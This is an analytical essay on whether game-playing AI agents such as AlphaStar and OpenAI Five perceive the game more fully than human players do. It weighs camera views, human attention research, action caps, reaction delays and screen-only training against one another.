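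The camera view does not limit what AlphaStar knows about its own units. When a human player moves her view to her base, she loses sight of her Marines. AlphaStar would still receive each Marine's exact health, and it could send a wounded one to a safe spot without moving the camera back. It could not order the Marines to shoot at a particular enemy, because that enemy would be outside the camera view.

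Moving the camera also takes the agent time. AlphaStar observes the game every 370 milliseconds on average and issues one action per observation. Moving the camera to a place and then giving one order there takes two actions, or about 0.74 seconds. If it cycled through five places at that pace, each would be off camera for about three seconds, close to the human's 3.2. But the agent can keep track of its own bases from the list, so it needs these rounds only to inspect enemies or to carry out actions that require the camera.

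With this camera, AlphaStar reached Battle.net's highest league with all three races and ranked above 99.8% of human players. Its best rating was 6,275 MMR, as Protoss, while TLO's rating averaged 6,336. So the agent did not need the whole-map view to beat most people. The difference between 6,275 and January's 7,000 cannot be attributed to the camera, because the January figure came from an internal leaderboard and DeepMind had since tightened the action cap and extended the agent to all three races and several maps.

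### A comparison that changes only the interface

The best evidence on the camera itself is a small experiment in the *Nature* paper. Vinyals and colleagues tested two supervised agents, one with the camera interface and one without, against Elite, one of the stronger computer opponents that come with the game. Both agents had only learned to imitate human games and had not yet gone through reinforcement learning.

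| Supervised agent | Win rate against Elite |
|---|---|
| With camera | 87% |
| Without camera | 96% |

The agent with the camera lost 13 of its 100 games, roughly three times as many as the four lost by the agent without it. A gap this large would occur by luck only a few times in a hundred. Vinyals and colleagues conclude only that the camera view reduces performance. This is consistent with an earlier result, in which January's supervised agent, which had no camera, beat Elite in 95% of its games.

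The *Nature* paper reports that extra training on 16,000 winning games by very strong players also raised a supervised agent's win rate against Elite from 87% to 96%, in games between two Protoss players. In this test, then, dropping the camera helped about as much as extra training on expert games.

Another way to read the gap is to convert it into Elo points. In the standard Elo system, a player with win rate p against an opponent is stronger than that opponent by

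400 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p)) points

This puts the agent without the camera about 552 points above Elite and the agent with it about 330 points above. The 222-point difference corresponds to an expected win rate of about 78% for the agent without the camera in games between the two. This estimate is only a rough guide because it assumes that strength can be measured on a single scale, whereas in StarCraft II strategy A can beat B, and B can beat C, while C beats A.

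The experiment also mixes two effects. An agent with a camera has less information, and it must also learn when to move the camera and use steps to move it. Either effect could have caused the extra defeats. The action cap probably did not, because Vinyals and colleagues found that it made no difference to a supervised agent's strength. Testing an agent that saw everything but still had to move a camera before giving certain orders would separate the two effects, but DeepMind did not report such a test.

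It is hard to say whether the gap would be larger or smaller against a professional. DeepMind put Elite at around the level of a human in the gold league, the third lowest of seven. A professional would attack in several places on purpose, so the missing information should hurt the agent more. But with reinforcement learning, an agent can learn where to look. In the January comparison, where both agents had trained with reinforcement learning, the camera agent nearly caught up.

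The two comparisons also used different cameras. According to DeepMind, the January agent could perceive only what was on screen and act only on locations within view. The *Nature* version's camera kept the agent's own units in the list even when they were off screen, and let the agent send them to places outside the view. The stricter January camera produced the smaller gap, although one would expect the opposite. The most likely explanation is that reinforcement learning taught the January agent to manage its camera well. But a league of similar agents may also be a poor test of attention, since its members might rarely attack on several fronts.

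### The "fake camera" dispute

When DeepMind (2019) presented the *Nature* version of AlphaStar, it wrote that the agent now had "the same kind of constraints that humans play under", including a camera, and played with "similar information to what human players would have". Liu disagrees and calls the camera "fake".

An agent that gives orders through the raw interface never needs a camera, and Liu writes that Blizzard did not provide one for that mode. Liu infers that DeepMind built its own camera by removing details from the entries for enemy units outside a rectangle. The agent can still see and select its own units everywhere. A human can select off-screen units only with control groups, which are keyboard shortcuts for sets of units saved in advance, and Liu considers these far less flexible.

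What the camera hides matters more for parity than the fact that DeepMind built it, and the two sides agree on what it hides. Two years before Liu's critique, Vinyals and colleagues wrote that their agent could select any set of units anywhere, which humans can do to a lesser extent with control groups. They added that the agent could target locations outside the camera view more accurately than humans can, but was less accurate than humans within the view.

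They disagree about whether this matters in play. Vinyals and colleagues write that the agent "does not seem to exploit these extra capabilities", which they attribute to the "human prior". AlphaStar first learns to imitate human games, and its later training penalises it for straying too far from what it learned. Since humans mostly command units they are looking at, an agent that imitates them should mostly do the same.

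This is a reasonable argument, but it isn't a measurement. The paper supports it by citing TLO, who had played against the January version. He wrote that the new agent "feels very fair", and that it no longer catches everything when he does several things at once. His account is good evidence that the camera limits the agent, but he doesn't say whether the agent commands units outside its view. TLO had also advised DeepMind on the limits and is one of the paper's authors, so his approval is not independent.

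Liu's evidence has the same gap, because the interface shows what the agent can do but not how often it does it. Liu also counted how often each side moved the camera in 90 published replays, but that count measures how players spend their actions, not where the units were when the agent gave them orders.

Korzekwa reports more direct evidence from 2019, when players who believed they had met AlphaStar on Battle.net shared their replays. The suspected agent used no control groups. As far as Korzekwa knows, nobody plays that way at a high level. Without control groups, a human would have to move her view to a unit before selecting it, whereas AlphaStar can pick units directly from the list. The replays suggest that it did so, but they do not show whether those units were on or off its screen.

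The published games could settle this part of the dispute. DeepMind released all the games AlphaStar played online, and Liu's count shows that replays record camera moves, so someone could work out what share of AlphaStar's orders went to units outside its view and compare it with its human opponents' share. If AlphaStar's share were much higher, Liu would be right that it exploits the difference.

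An agent can benefit from off-camera information without giving any off-camera orders, so a low share of such orders would not make its view equal to a human's. While its camera is on the base, AlphaStar still receives the health of every Marine at the front, so it can tell when it starts losing the fight and move the camera back at that moment. A human player gets only an alert that the Marines are under attack and has to guess how long she can safely look away.

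## Which human attention limits does an agent lack?

A player takes in only part of a fight at a time, even when all of it fits on her screen. The eye sees fine detail only in an area about two degrees across at the centre of its gaze, roughly the width of a thumb at arm's length. A 27-inch widescreen monitor 40 inches away is about 33 degrees wide, so the sharp area covers about half a percent of the screen. If the viewport is 32 game units wide, as AlphaStar's camera is, the sharp area fits four or five Marines standing close together.

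To see anything outside the centre of her gaze in detail, a player has to move her eyes in quick jumps called saccades. People typically make about three a second and take in very little during each jump. Away from the centre of gaze, neighbouring shapes also interfere with one another, an effect called crowding. Franconeri (2013), in *The Nature and Status of Visual Resources*, demonstrates it with letters off to one side of the reader's gaze, which seem to float about or swap identities. A row of health bars at the edge of a fight is a similar arrangement.

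Attention can also move while the eyes stay still. *Tracking multiple independent targets* (Pylyshyn and Storm, 1988) collects earlier estimates of its speed, which range from 4 to 33 milliseconds per degree. Moving attention across ten degrees of screen would therefore take about 40 to 330 milliseconds.

People can miss even large events outside their attention. In an experiment that Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris published in 1999, viewers counted the passes in a video of people playing with a basketball, and about half of them failed to notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through the game. Similarly, people who are tracking several moving objects can detect changes to those objects, but not to others on the screen, even those lying in between.

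### How many moving objects a person can follow

Pylyshyn and Storm showed seven students ten identical white crosses. Between one and five of them flashed for ten seconds to mark them as targets, and then all ten moved at random for 7 to 15 seconds. The students had to keep their eyes on a square in the centre, and a trial ended if an eye tracker detected that their gaze had strayed by more than two degrees. During the movement, a cross briefly turned into a solid square, and the students had to press a key only if that cross was a target. Because the crosses looked the same, students could identify a target only if they had followed it from the start.

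With one target, no student missed more than 8% of the target flashes. With five, they missed 14% on average, and individual students missed between 6% and 28%.

A student could in principle track several moving targets by checking them one after another and remembering where each one was. In a second experiment, Pylyshyn and Storm chose speeds and distances at which, by their calculations, this method would succeed no more than about 40% of the time. People succeeded 87% of the time, which suggested they were following several targets in parallel. But if attention can jump to a new target every 33 milliseconds, which later evidence makes plausible, checking the targets in turn might be enough.

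The number of objects people can track depends on how fast the objects move, though textbooks often put the limit at about four. Alvarez and Franconeri (2007), in *How many objects can you track?*, found that people could follow up to eight objects at slow speeds, but only one at the fastest. They varied the speed for each number of targets from one to eight to find the fastest speed at which people still reached a set accuracy, according to *Multiple Object Tracking Without Pre-attentive Indexing*.

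Researchers disagree about why speed makes tracking harder. One explanation is that fast objects pass close to one another more often, so a viewer has more chances to confuse a target with its neighbour. But *Tracking a single fast-moving object exhausts attentional resources* reports that even when objects were widely spaced, people could track two targets only at much lower speeds than they could track one. That result favours the view that targets share a limited resource.

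Adamian, Akalan and Andersen (2026), in *Object speed and distractor number affect performance but not attentional allocation*, separated these explanations by recording brain activity. In their first experiment, 17 people tracked four of eight identical discs for four seconds and then picked out the four targets. They got all four right in 97% of trials at 3.8 degrees a second, 90% at twice that speed and 82% at the top speed of just over 10 degrees a second. Guessing would succeed in one trial in 70. In a second experiment, 41 people tracked four discs among 8, 12 or 16 at a fixed speed, and their accuracy fell from 86% to 77% as the number of discs increased.

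The targets and the other discs flickered at different rates, so the researchers could separate the brain's responses to the two groups. Attention strengthened the response to the targets, and this boost did not weaken with higher speeds or more discs. An earlier study from the same laboratory found that the boost weakens as the number of targets rises. Watching more units therefore seems to leave less attention for each, whereas speed and clutter seem to make the same amount of attention less likely to succeed.

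These results suggest that speed alone should not stop a player from following a StarCraft fight. A Marine walks about three game units a second, or about three degrees a second on the monitor described above, which is slower than the slowest discs. Clutter is a bigger problem, because Marines often fight shoulder to shoulder, while the laboratory displays kept objects apart.

The laboratory task is also easier in one way, because participants only have to report which objects were targets. A player has to know both where the Marines are and which one is badly wounded, which *The Role of Spatial Configuration in Multiple Identity Tracking* describes as binding identities to moving objects. But she can move her eyes, and her units differ from the enemy's in colour and often in shape.

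### What records of StarCraft II games show

*Video Game Telemetry as a Critical Tool* (Thompson, Blair and colleagues, 2013) analysed one recorded game from each of 3,360 StarCraft II players at seven skill levels, from the Bronze league to professional (55 players). The recordings contain every command and viewport movement, but no eye movements.

The researchers grouped the viewport movements into periods when the view stayed in roughly the same place for at least about 230 milliseconds. They called a period a perception-action cycle if the player also acted during it. (Selecting units by keyboard shortcut didn't count, because the shortcut can itself move the view.) These cycles took up about 87% of playing time. Action latency, the time from the start of a cycle to the first action in it, averaged 0.72 seconds across the sample.

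The researchers trained classifiers to distinguish between players two levels apart, such as Gold and Diamond, to find out which measures separated good players from weaker ones. Action latency was among the two most useful measures in four of the five comparisons. In the fifth, between Diamond players and professionals, it ranked fourth, behind actions per minute and two measures of shortcut use. A later study, *Robustness of performance during domain change in an esport*, calls the same delay "looking-doing latency" and bases its measure of skill on it.

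A typical Bronze player spent about five seconds at one place in each cycle, and a professional about half that, but the number of actions per cycle hardly changed with skill. Thompson and colleagues suspect that practice makes some tasks automatic, which frees attention for others. For example, how fast players built workers helped distinguish the lower leagues from one another, but not Diamond players from professionals.

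Action latency includes the time spent deciding and moving the hand as well as perceiving, and a player who plans her order before moving the view has less to work out on arrival. Still, part of the 0.72 seconds presumably goes on finding the unit that matters in the new view, which an agent given a list of units does not have to do.

### Where skilled players look

Eye trackers can show where a player looks within a single view. In *Difference in gaze control ability between low and high skill players*, Jeong, Nakagawa and colleagues (2022) recorded the eye movements of seven skilled and nine less skilled players of the original StarCraft. Each played three custom three-minute tasks. In the hardest, they had to fight with one unit in one area while producing buildings and units in two others.

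The skilled players averaged 208 points in this task and the others 156, although both groups made about 260 key presses and clicks a minute. The skilled players' gaze spread more widely from side to side, and they made more saccades, moved their eyes faster during each one, and spent a larger share of their time looking at the minimap. According to the abstract, their saccades were also larger, but the results show no significant difference in length.

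*Esports experts have a wide gaze distribution and short gaze fixation duration* (Jeong, Kudo and colleagues, 2024) repeated the approach with League of Legends, a team game similar to Dota 2. Eleven players ranked gold or higher and nine lower-ranked players each fought stronger and weaker computer opponents. Against the stronger opponents, the higher-ranked players looked at a wider area and rested their gaze on each point for less time. Against the weaker ones, the two groups' averages did not differ significantly on either measure.

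Both studies suggest that skilled players collect information faster, but neither shows that their eye movements make them win. The groups were small, and everyone in the League of Legends study had to play the same character, which the experts knew far better than the others did. The experts may have needed shorter looks because they already knew what to expect. Even the best players in these studies still took in the scene one part at a time.

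### What "attention" means in a network

According to Vinyals and colleagues, AlphaStar's list of units includes objects that others cover on the screen, so a stack that looks like one aircraft to a human has a separate entry for each aircraft in it. AlphaStar processes this list with self-attention, which relates every item in a set to every other.

In the standard version, each unit i starts as a row of numbers that represents its type, health, position and so on. The layer multiplies this row by three tables of learned numbers to produce a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. The query represents what is relevant to this unit, the key represents what the unit offers to others, and the value holds the information it will pass on. The layer then scores every pair of units:

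sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

Here d is the length of the key, and the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding up the results. The layer converts the scores into positive weights that add up to one for each unit:

wᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ)

Finally, it gives unit i a new description, the weighted sum Σⱼ wᵢⱼvⱼ. Suppose a Marine's scores are 2 for a wounded enemy, 1 for a healthy one and 0 for a distant worker. The weights are then 67%, 24% and 9%, so the Marine's new description contains mostly information about the wounded enemy.

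The weights add up to one, so more weight for one unit leaves less for the rest, but this limit differs from the limit on a person's attention. The layer computes a separate set of weights for each unit, so giving one enemy more weight in the Marine's set doesn't reduce the weights in the set of the Marine next to it. Networks usually compute several such sets for each unit in parallel. The layer also has to compare the Marine with the worker before it can give the worker a weight of 9%, whereas a player who is watching something else may never notice the worker's health.

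Training sets the tables of numbers, so the weights reflect what helped the agent imitate human players or win games. Nothing in the method limits the agent to four units or makes it take longer to reach a distant part of the screen. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of units, from 3,600 for 60 units to 262,144 for a full list of 512, but a graphics processor does many of them at once. AlphaStar's total delay between receiving an observation and acting on it is about 110 milliseconds.

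### A fight with 60 units

Suppose 30 Marines are fighting 30 enemy units, all within one viewport. AlphaStar observes the game every 370 milliseconds on average, or about 2.7 times a second. People move their eyes at close to that rate, but each look updates a player's information only about the units near the centre of her gaze, while each of AlphaStar's observations updates all 60.

| Observer | Units read per look | Looks per second | Time to read all 60 |
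|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar | 60 | 2.7 | 0.37 s |
| Player reading four health bars per look | 4 | 3 | 5 s |
| Player reading one health bar per look | 1 | 3 | 20 s |

Suppose enemies start firing at one Marine, which will die in two seconds unless it retreats. A human player who scans the whole fight at four health bars per look has a 40% chance of looking at that Marine before it dies, though sometimes too late to help. At one bar per look, the chance is 10%. AlphaStar receives the Marine's health about five times in those two seconds.

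Tracking units is a separate task from reading their health. A player who can track four moving units is following about 7% of the units in the fight, and she has to find the others again when she needs them. The agent's list contains the current position of every unit.

### How experts reduce the handicap

These figures overstate a human player's difficulty, because no competent player checks 60 units in order. She knows most of the damage falls on the front line. If eight Marines are there, she can read all their health bars in two looks, which takes about two thirds of a second. In an orderly fight, then, AlphaStar gets its readings less than twice as often as she does. Her disadvantage grows again when damage lands somewhere unexpected, such as when an explosion hits the middle of her army.

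Experts can also treat several units as one. *Ensemble perception during multiple-object tracking* describes early experiments by the psychologist Steven Yantis in which people tracked targets more accurately when they imagined them as the corners of a single shape. *Design guidelines for animated data visualization based on perceptual capacity limits* puts the limit at three or four "objects/clusters". At that limit, four clusters of 15 units each would include all 60 units in the fight.

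Grouping saves the player effort but loses detail, so it helps her follow the course of the battle much more than it helps her save individual units. She can see that her left flank is shrinking, which is often enough to decide whether to retreat, but not which Marine there has 9 health and should move back. An agent that receives each unit's health can make both decisions from the same observation.

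Practice may raise the limits themselves. *Hemifield Effects in Multiple Identity Tracking* notes that people differ in tracking ability and that workers with heavy spatial demands, such as radar operators, show evidence of expertise. It is less clear whether years of StarCraft have the same effect, because the telemetry and eye-tracking studies did not test how many moving objects their players could follow.

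Human players also get information from sound, which AlphaStar's inputs do not include. A player can hear weapons, spells and spoken warnings without moving her eyes. AlphaStar's map marks where units are under attack, which replaces part of what the warnings provide. Hearing probably helps most with a single distinctive event, such as a powerful spell, because the noise of 60 units firing reveals little about any one of them.

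### What an agent can still miss

AlphaStar decides at each step how long to wait before its next observation. The wait can last several seconds, during which the agent receives nothing. If it chooses to wait two seconds just before enemies open fire on a Marine, it may learn of the attack only when the Marine is dead. A human sees the game more continuously, and sudden movement at the edge of her vision can draw her eyes towards it.

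AlphaStar's memory is also limited. It carries information from one step to the next in a long short-term memory, a network component that stores the past as a fixed number of values. Once an enemy unit is back in the fog, the agent has to rely on what this memory has kept. A human player also has to rely on memory, and the interface doesn't guarantee that the agent will remember better.

A network also learns from its training games which units matter, so it may give too little weight to a threat that rarely appeared in them. MaNa's harassment of the camera prototype may have been such a threat.

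These failures have different triggers from a human's. A person tracks targets less accurately as their number rises, even when the targets are familiar, whereas AlphaStar is most likely to fail when a situation is unfamiliar or changes between its observations. AlphaStar may also cope less well with 60 units than with ten because more units make the decision harder, but it still receives each unit's health just as exactly and promptly.

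## Why do caps on action speed and precision leave these advantages in place?

Many people who watched AlphaStar's January 2019 matches complained that it had won by acting faster and more accurately than any human could. DeepMind limited the agent's actions more strictly before it played on Battle.net, allowing at most 22 non-duplicate actions in a five-second window, or 264 a minute. Vinyals and colleagues write that there is "no universally accepted notion of fairness" for such matches, so they set the limits in consultation with professional players and Blizzard employees.

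A monitoring layer between the agent and the game enforces the cap. AlphaStar's orders pass through this layer but its observations do not, so the agent receives the same list of units whether it has 22 actions left or none.

### What a limit on actions leaves unchanged

A cap on action speed limits how many actions an agent can take, and added aiming error makes some of them miss. Neither changes the information the agent uses to choose its actions. If it has more information than its human opponent, it can still choose each action better than the human does.

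The same argument can be written as a formula. Let A be the set of actions that the limits allow, o the player's observation, s the state of the game, and u(a, s) the benefit of taking action a in that state. The best average result she can achieve is

V = E[ max over a in A of E(u(a, s) | o) ]

The inner E is the average benefit of an action, given what the player has observed. She takes the action with the highest average benefit, and the outer E averages that benefit over everything she might observe. A cap shrinks A, and an aiming error lowers u. Extra information affects V only through o. The player can always ignore extra detail, so for any given A and u it cannot lower V.

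The detail raises V only if it sometimes changes which action is best, and the whole argument depends on this premise. If every Marine in a fight has full health, a player who knows the exact numbers can't choose a better action than one who sees only full health bars. Agents that had memorised the fixed battles of SMAC gained little from exact numbers for a similar reason.

An example shows how a cap and information interact. Suppose two players each have twelve Marines, three of which will die in the next few seconds unless they retreat, and each order moves one Marine. One player knows every Marine's health, while the other cannot tell the Marines apart and picks which to move at random. This exaggerates a human's ignorance but simplifies the arithmetic.

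| Orders allowed | Marines saved, health known | Marines saved on average, random choice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.75 | 2.25 |
| 6 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

With twelve orders, the uninformed player can move all her units and lose none. With only three, she can lose units because she doesn't know which ones to move and can't move them all. Tightening a cap can therefore widen the gap between the two players. Only a very tight cap narrows it, because neither player can then do much.

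If aiming errors spoil one order in five, both players' results fall by a fifth. Three orders then save 2.4 Marines for the informed player and 0.6 for the other, so the informed player still saves four times as many. AlphaStar's aim is already slightly coarse because it picks target locations from a grid of 256 by 256 cells. Liu proposes adding an error rate of at least 5% to future agents' control, but that would leave their lists of units exact.

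Liu describes a case in which AlphaStar had both kinds of advantage. A human player sent Zerglings, small fast attackers, to kill AlphaStar's Probes, the workers that gather its minerals. Liu thinks a sensible human would have withdrawn all the Probes. AlphaStar instead fought back with them, moved the injured ones to safety, and lost none. Liu presents this as superhuman control, since the units overlapped and were hard to click. But AlphaStar also had to know which Probes were injured, and its list contained that information even for overlapping units. Limiting its clicks to human precision would have made the defence harder to carry out, but AlphaStar would still have known which Probes to save.

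### Choosing when to act

A cap also leaves the agent free to choose when to use its actions. AlphaStar averages one action every 370 milliseconds, or about 162 a minute. That is well under the cap of 264, so the cap matters mainly in busy moments. The rule allows the agent to use all 22 actions in the first second or two of a five-second window and then wait.

The January version of AlphaStar shows how much timing can matter. According to Korzekwa, MaNa was faster than AlphaStar in their second game, both on average (270 APM to 180) and at peak over five seconds (615 to 495). But MaNa peaked early in the game, by switching rapidly between his workers and his main building, while AlphaStar peaked in the battle that probably decided the match. Korzekwa looked at peaks in other professional games and found no clear case of a human exceeding 400 to 450 APM in combat alone. AlphaStar averaged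 over 400 APM for five seconds of combat on 14 occasions.

To save its actions for the decisive moment, an agent must know when that moment has come. An agent that sees every front at once, as this version did, can recognise the moment without first using actions to search for it.

The later cap removed much of the speed advantage. In the Battle.net replays that Korzekwa examined, the suspected agent's peaks reached only 380 APM and came outside combat. (The game counts actions differently from DeepMind's monitoring layer, so a peak of 380 doesn't mean that the agent broke its cap.) TLO wrote that its control was excellent and precise but no longer felt superhuman. The replays support him on speed, though he was not an independent judge.

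### Actions spent on looking

A human player spends some of her actions on camera moves and clicks that only gather information. An agent that gets the same facts in a list can spend those actions on giving orders, so an equal cap still leaves it with more useful actions.

Liu tried to measure this difference in the published games of AlphaStar's Protoss version. On average, 68% of the agent's actions in a game were not camera moves, compared with 50% of its human opponents' actions. If both sides took exactly 264 actions a minute in these proportions, AlphaStar would have about 180 left for playing and the human would have 132. An agent with no camera could use all 264 for playing, twice as many as the human.

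Liu's own estimate uses effective actions per minute (EPM), which excludes redundant clicks. AlphaStar averaged 182.1 EPM and its opponents 154.2. Liu multiplied these figures by each side's share of non-camera actions and got 124.2 non-camera effective actions a minute for the agent and 78.4 for the humans, a 58% advantage. Most of this advantage comes from the agent's larger non-camera share, since it would still be about 34% if EPM were equal.

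These figures come from a single-author preprint, and there are two reasons to think they overstate the gap. The first is how replays record camera moves. AlphaStar jumps straight to a new place, whereas many people scroll by pushing the mouse against the edge of the screen. Liu notes that each scroll generates an action, so one look by a human can count as several camera moves. On average, he found 859 camera moves per game for the human players and 323 for AlphaStar. If only half of the 859 were separate looks, about 67% of the humans' actions would be non-camera actions, and the difference between their share and AlphaStar's would almost disappear.

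Liu's multiplication may also subtract camera moves twice. Korzekwa warns that the replay tool he used leaves camera updates out of its action counts, and the game's EPM may leave them out too. Liu's own numbers are some evidence that it does. The human players performed 80% more actions per game than AlphaStar when Liu counted camera moves, and 37% more when he did not. The game's APM puts them 24% ahead, which is closer to the count without camera moves. If EPM does exclude camera moves, the fair comparison is 182.1 for AlphaStar with 154.2 for the human players, and AlphaStar's advantage shrinks from 58% to 18%.

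The figures may also understate how many actions humans use to look at things. Korzekwa did not know why MaNa kept switching between his workers and his main building, but one of his guesses was that MaNa was trying to watch two things at once. Selecting a unit brings up its details, so some clicks that look redundant may be a player's way of checking on something. EPM discards these repeated clicks, and Liu's camera count doesn't include them either.

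An agent can save some of the actions that people use to look around, but Liu's data do not establish how many. The comparison also involves the version of AlphaStar that needed a camera to inspect enemy units. The January agents certainly saved more.

### What a reaction delay changes

A reaction delay comes closer than an action cap to limiting an agent's information, because the agent has to act on older observations. OpenAI lengthened its Dota 2 agent's reaction delay during the project, and the results show which advantages a delay can remove.

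In June 2018, Greg Brockman told The Register that OpenAI Five reacted in 82.5 milliseconds on average. An event reached the agent one and a half frames after it happened, and the agent could respond on the next frame. In August, The Register (2018) reported that the reaction time had risen to 200 milliseconds, but that the bots "still have the upper hand" because they received the whole state of the game at once.

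The final version was slower still, with an average reaction time of about 217 milliseconds. Berner and colleagues explain that the agent's next observation comes one to four frames after an event, and that the game then runs for four more frames while the network computes its response. The full delay is five to eight frames, or 167 to 267 milliseconds. They compare this with a human reaction time of 250 milliseconds measured in the laboratory, and think a person in the middle of a Dota match probably reacts more slowly than that.

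Mike Cook, an AI researcher at Falmouth University according to Computing's *Video games, not killer robots, might hold the future of AI*, had a different objection, which concerned how much information OpenAI Five takes in. He commented on Twitter while it was losing to the professional team Pain Gaming, and the pseudonymous writer gwern collected his comments in August 2018. Cook accepted the 200-millisecond figure but added that in this time the agent reads the entire state of the game, including things off the screen and things that a human has to click to see. He called this "human-comparable reaction time, but superhuman information processing". In another comment, he called the agent bad at big decisions and "surgical" at small ones.

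Readers of gwern's thread on Reddit argued about disabling spells, which briefly stop an enemy hero from acting and can interrupt a spell that the enemy is casting. One reader believed the 200-millisecond figure but still found the agent's instant disabling of one hero superhuman and unfair. Another pointed out that the agent reacted this quickly to anything on the visible part of the map, while people attend to only part of it, and only intermittently. These are impressions from anonymous viewers, one of whom wanted the replays to check the timing. But their disagreement concerns two causes, which a simple model can separate.

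Suppose an enemy hero begins a spell that takes half a second to cast, and a player must respond before it finishes. A human who happens to be watching that hero responds after 250 milliseconds and succeeds, as does OpenAI Five. Now suppose she is looking at five enemies in turn, for a third of a second each. She notices the spell only if she is already looking at the right enemy or gets to it within the next quarter of a second. The chance of that is

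(0.33 + 0.25) / 1.67 = 35%

where 1.67 seconds is the time she takes to look at all five.

| Player | Average response time | Interrupts a 0.5-second spell | Interrupts a 1-second spell |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Five | 0.22 s | 100% | 100% |
| Human watching the right enemy | 0.25 s | 100% | 100% |
| Human looking at five enemies in turn | 0.78 s | 35% | 65% |
| Agent with a fixed delay of 0.78 s | 0.78 s | 0% | 100% |

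Raising the agent's reaction time from 82.5 to about 200 milliseconds removed most of its advantage over a person who is already watching the right hero. In this model, the remaining advantage comes from constant monitoring, since the human's reflexes are almost as fast as the agent's and she fails only when she is looking elsewhere. A longer delay would not reproduce her results. An agent slowed to her average of 0.78 seconds would never interrupt the shorter spell and always interrupt the longer one, whereas she sometimes interrupts each.

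The model underestimates the human player. Sounds and sudden movement draw her attention, and a good player watches the enemy most likely to cast something dangerous, so she may well interrupt more than 35% of the shorter spells. But as long as she sometimes looks at the wrong hero, her responses will vary in a way that a fixed delay doesn't reproduce.

A delay also does little to limit an agent that can see an event coming. OpenAI (2018) reported that on 5 August 2018 OpenAI Five won two of three games against a team whose five members ranked in the top 0.05% of players. In PC Gamer's *How the OpenAI Five tore apart a team of Dota 2 pros*, one of them said he was about to kill an enemy hero when a courier, which carries items to heroes, delivered a healing salve at the "frame-perfect moment". The agent used the salve at once, and he was sure that no human could have done it.

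The agent may not have needed fast reflexes for this. If its observations included the courier's position, it could have prepared to use the salve before the courier arrived. Some luck probably helped too, since a hand-written script rather than the network controlled the courier, at least in the final system. A human could also have watched the courier approach, but she would have had to look away from the enemy who was about to kill her.

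Eight months later, Irpan (2019) thought the agent's reaction times in the match against OG looked more believable, like those of a player with very good mechanics rather than superhuman ones. He was not sure whether OpenAI had added more delay. Going by the published figures, the delay rose only slightly, from about 200 milliseconds to an average of 217. If so, the agent probably played differently, or people watched it differently. An impression of fair reaction times is weak evidence of how much the agent was observing.

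AlphaStar's delays also leave its observation advantage in place. If it observed the game at perfectly regular intervals of 370 milliseconds, an event would wait 185 milliseconds on average for the next observation. Adding the 110 milliseconds that the agent needs to process it and act gives about 295. The true average must be higher, because the intervals vary and an event is more likely to fall in a long one. AlphaStar is therefore probably slower than a person in a reaction-time experiment. But each observation covers every visible unit, so the same average delay applies to a Marine at the front and a worker in its most distant base.

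### What happened when DeepMind changed the cap

DeepMind's own tests show that tightening the caps weakens an agent, so caps do limit what it can do with its information. Vinyals and colleagues trained agents under caps ranging from zero to twice the normal limit, and one with no cap. They used a simplified setting with one map, only Protoss players and less training than the full agent received, and rated each agent by its games against a fixed set of test opponents.

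The normal cap produced the best rating, 1,540 Elo. The agent that could not act rated zero. The five other settings (10%, 25%, 50% and 200% of the normal cap, and no cap) produced ratings from 1,145 to 1,536. Vinyals and colleagues conclude that both tightening and loosening the cap made the agents weaker.

Tighter caps hurt, as one would expect from the Marines example once orders become scarce. An agent that knows three Marines are dying but can move only one has to let the other two die. Caps can therefore reduce an informed agent's advantage.

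Even so, the agents were strong with very few actions. No agent that could act rated below 1,145, including one limited to a tenth of the normal cap, or about 26 actions a minute. Elite, the built-in opponent, rated 603 on the same scale, and by the paper's rating formula that gap corresponds to a win rate of about 91%. A severe cap therefore leaves plenty of room for well-chosen actions, though this doesn't prove that information made the difference, since these agents may have had better strategies than Elite.

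The drop under looser caps is harder to explain. A perfect player could ignore any extra actions, so by the formula for V they could never make her worse. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that agents with more actions may refine their control of individual units instead of learning a variety of strategies. A trained agent falls short of perfect play, and its training can go wrong when its limits change. A real agent might also fail to use extra information well, but in the camera experiment the supervised agent with the wider view did better.

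DeepMind tested the camera and the cap in separate experiments, with different agents and opponents, so the results cannot show whether a wide view helps more or less when actions are limited. The ablation supports only the narrow claim that a cap reduces how much of its information an agent can use without giving both sides the same information.

Someone could still tighten an agent's cap until it won only half its games against a particular human. Liu recommends making agents mechanically weaker than people, so that they have to win through cleverer tactics, and suggests limits as low as 120 EPM, well below the 154 that AlphaStar's opponents averaged. Like a golf handicap, this might produce closer and more interesting games. The human would win more often, but the agent would already have identified the wounded Marine while she was still looking for it.

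## How do trained agents fare when they see only the screen?

An agent with an action cap still receives its list of exact values. A more direct remedy is to remove the list and train the agent on the picture that people see. Agents trained this way have beaten the best human players at some games, but StarCraft II has proved much harder.

In the early 2010s, before AlphaStar and OpenAI Five, DeepMind trained networks to play games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s console, from the pixels on the screen. Its method, deep Q-learning, trains a network to predict how much future reward each possible action will bring. According to *Applying supervised and reinforcement learning methods to create neural-network-based agents*, this method reached superhuman performance in many simple real-time games with few possible actions. Liu counts 17 actions in an Atari game, while Vinyals and colleagues estimate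 about 10²⁶ choices at each step in AlphaStar's version of StarCraft II.

Three-dimensional games also hide more from the player. In the Capture the Flag mode of Quake III Arena, two teams try to steal each other's flag. Each player sees only what one character sees, and has to turn round to see what is behind. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, 2018) reports on agents that received only pixels and game points. In a large tournament, the agents won more often than strong human players, both as teammates and as opponents.

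Such results show that an agent can do without a structured interface in a game with hidden opponents. They don't show how much stronger the agent would have been with exact positions, which would require comparing two similar agents, one given the screen image and the other given the structured data.

### StarCraft II with human-style inputs

In 2017, DeepMind and Blizzard published their StarCraft II software with baseline agents, which used feature layers and human-style commands. Liu writes that these agents could not beat even the easiest built-in opponent. Other researchers then made the task easier, for instance by bundling several commands into one, and AlphaStar switched to the raw interface.

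Liu compared the two interfaces on a small task. The agent plays Protoss and has 4,500 game updates, or about 200 seconds, to produce as many Probes (workers) as it can. It starts with 12 Probes and must build Pylons to support more than 15. With the raw interface, it chooses one of three actions and picks a unit from a list of eight, in which the main building always comes first. With the human-style interface, it must click on a unit's position on the screen to select it, and it can also move the camera.

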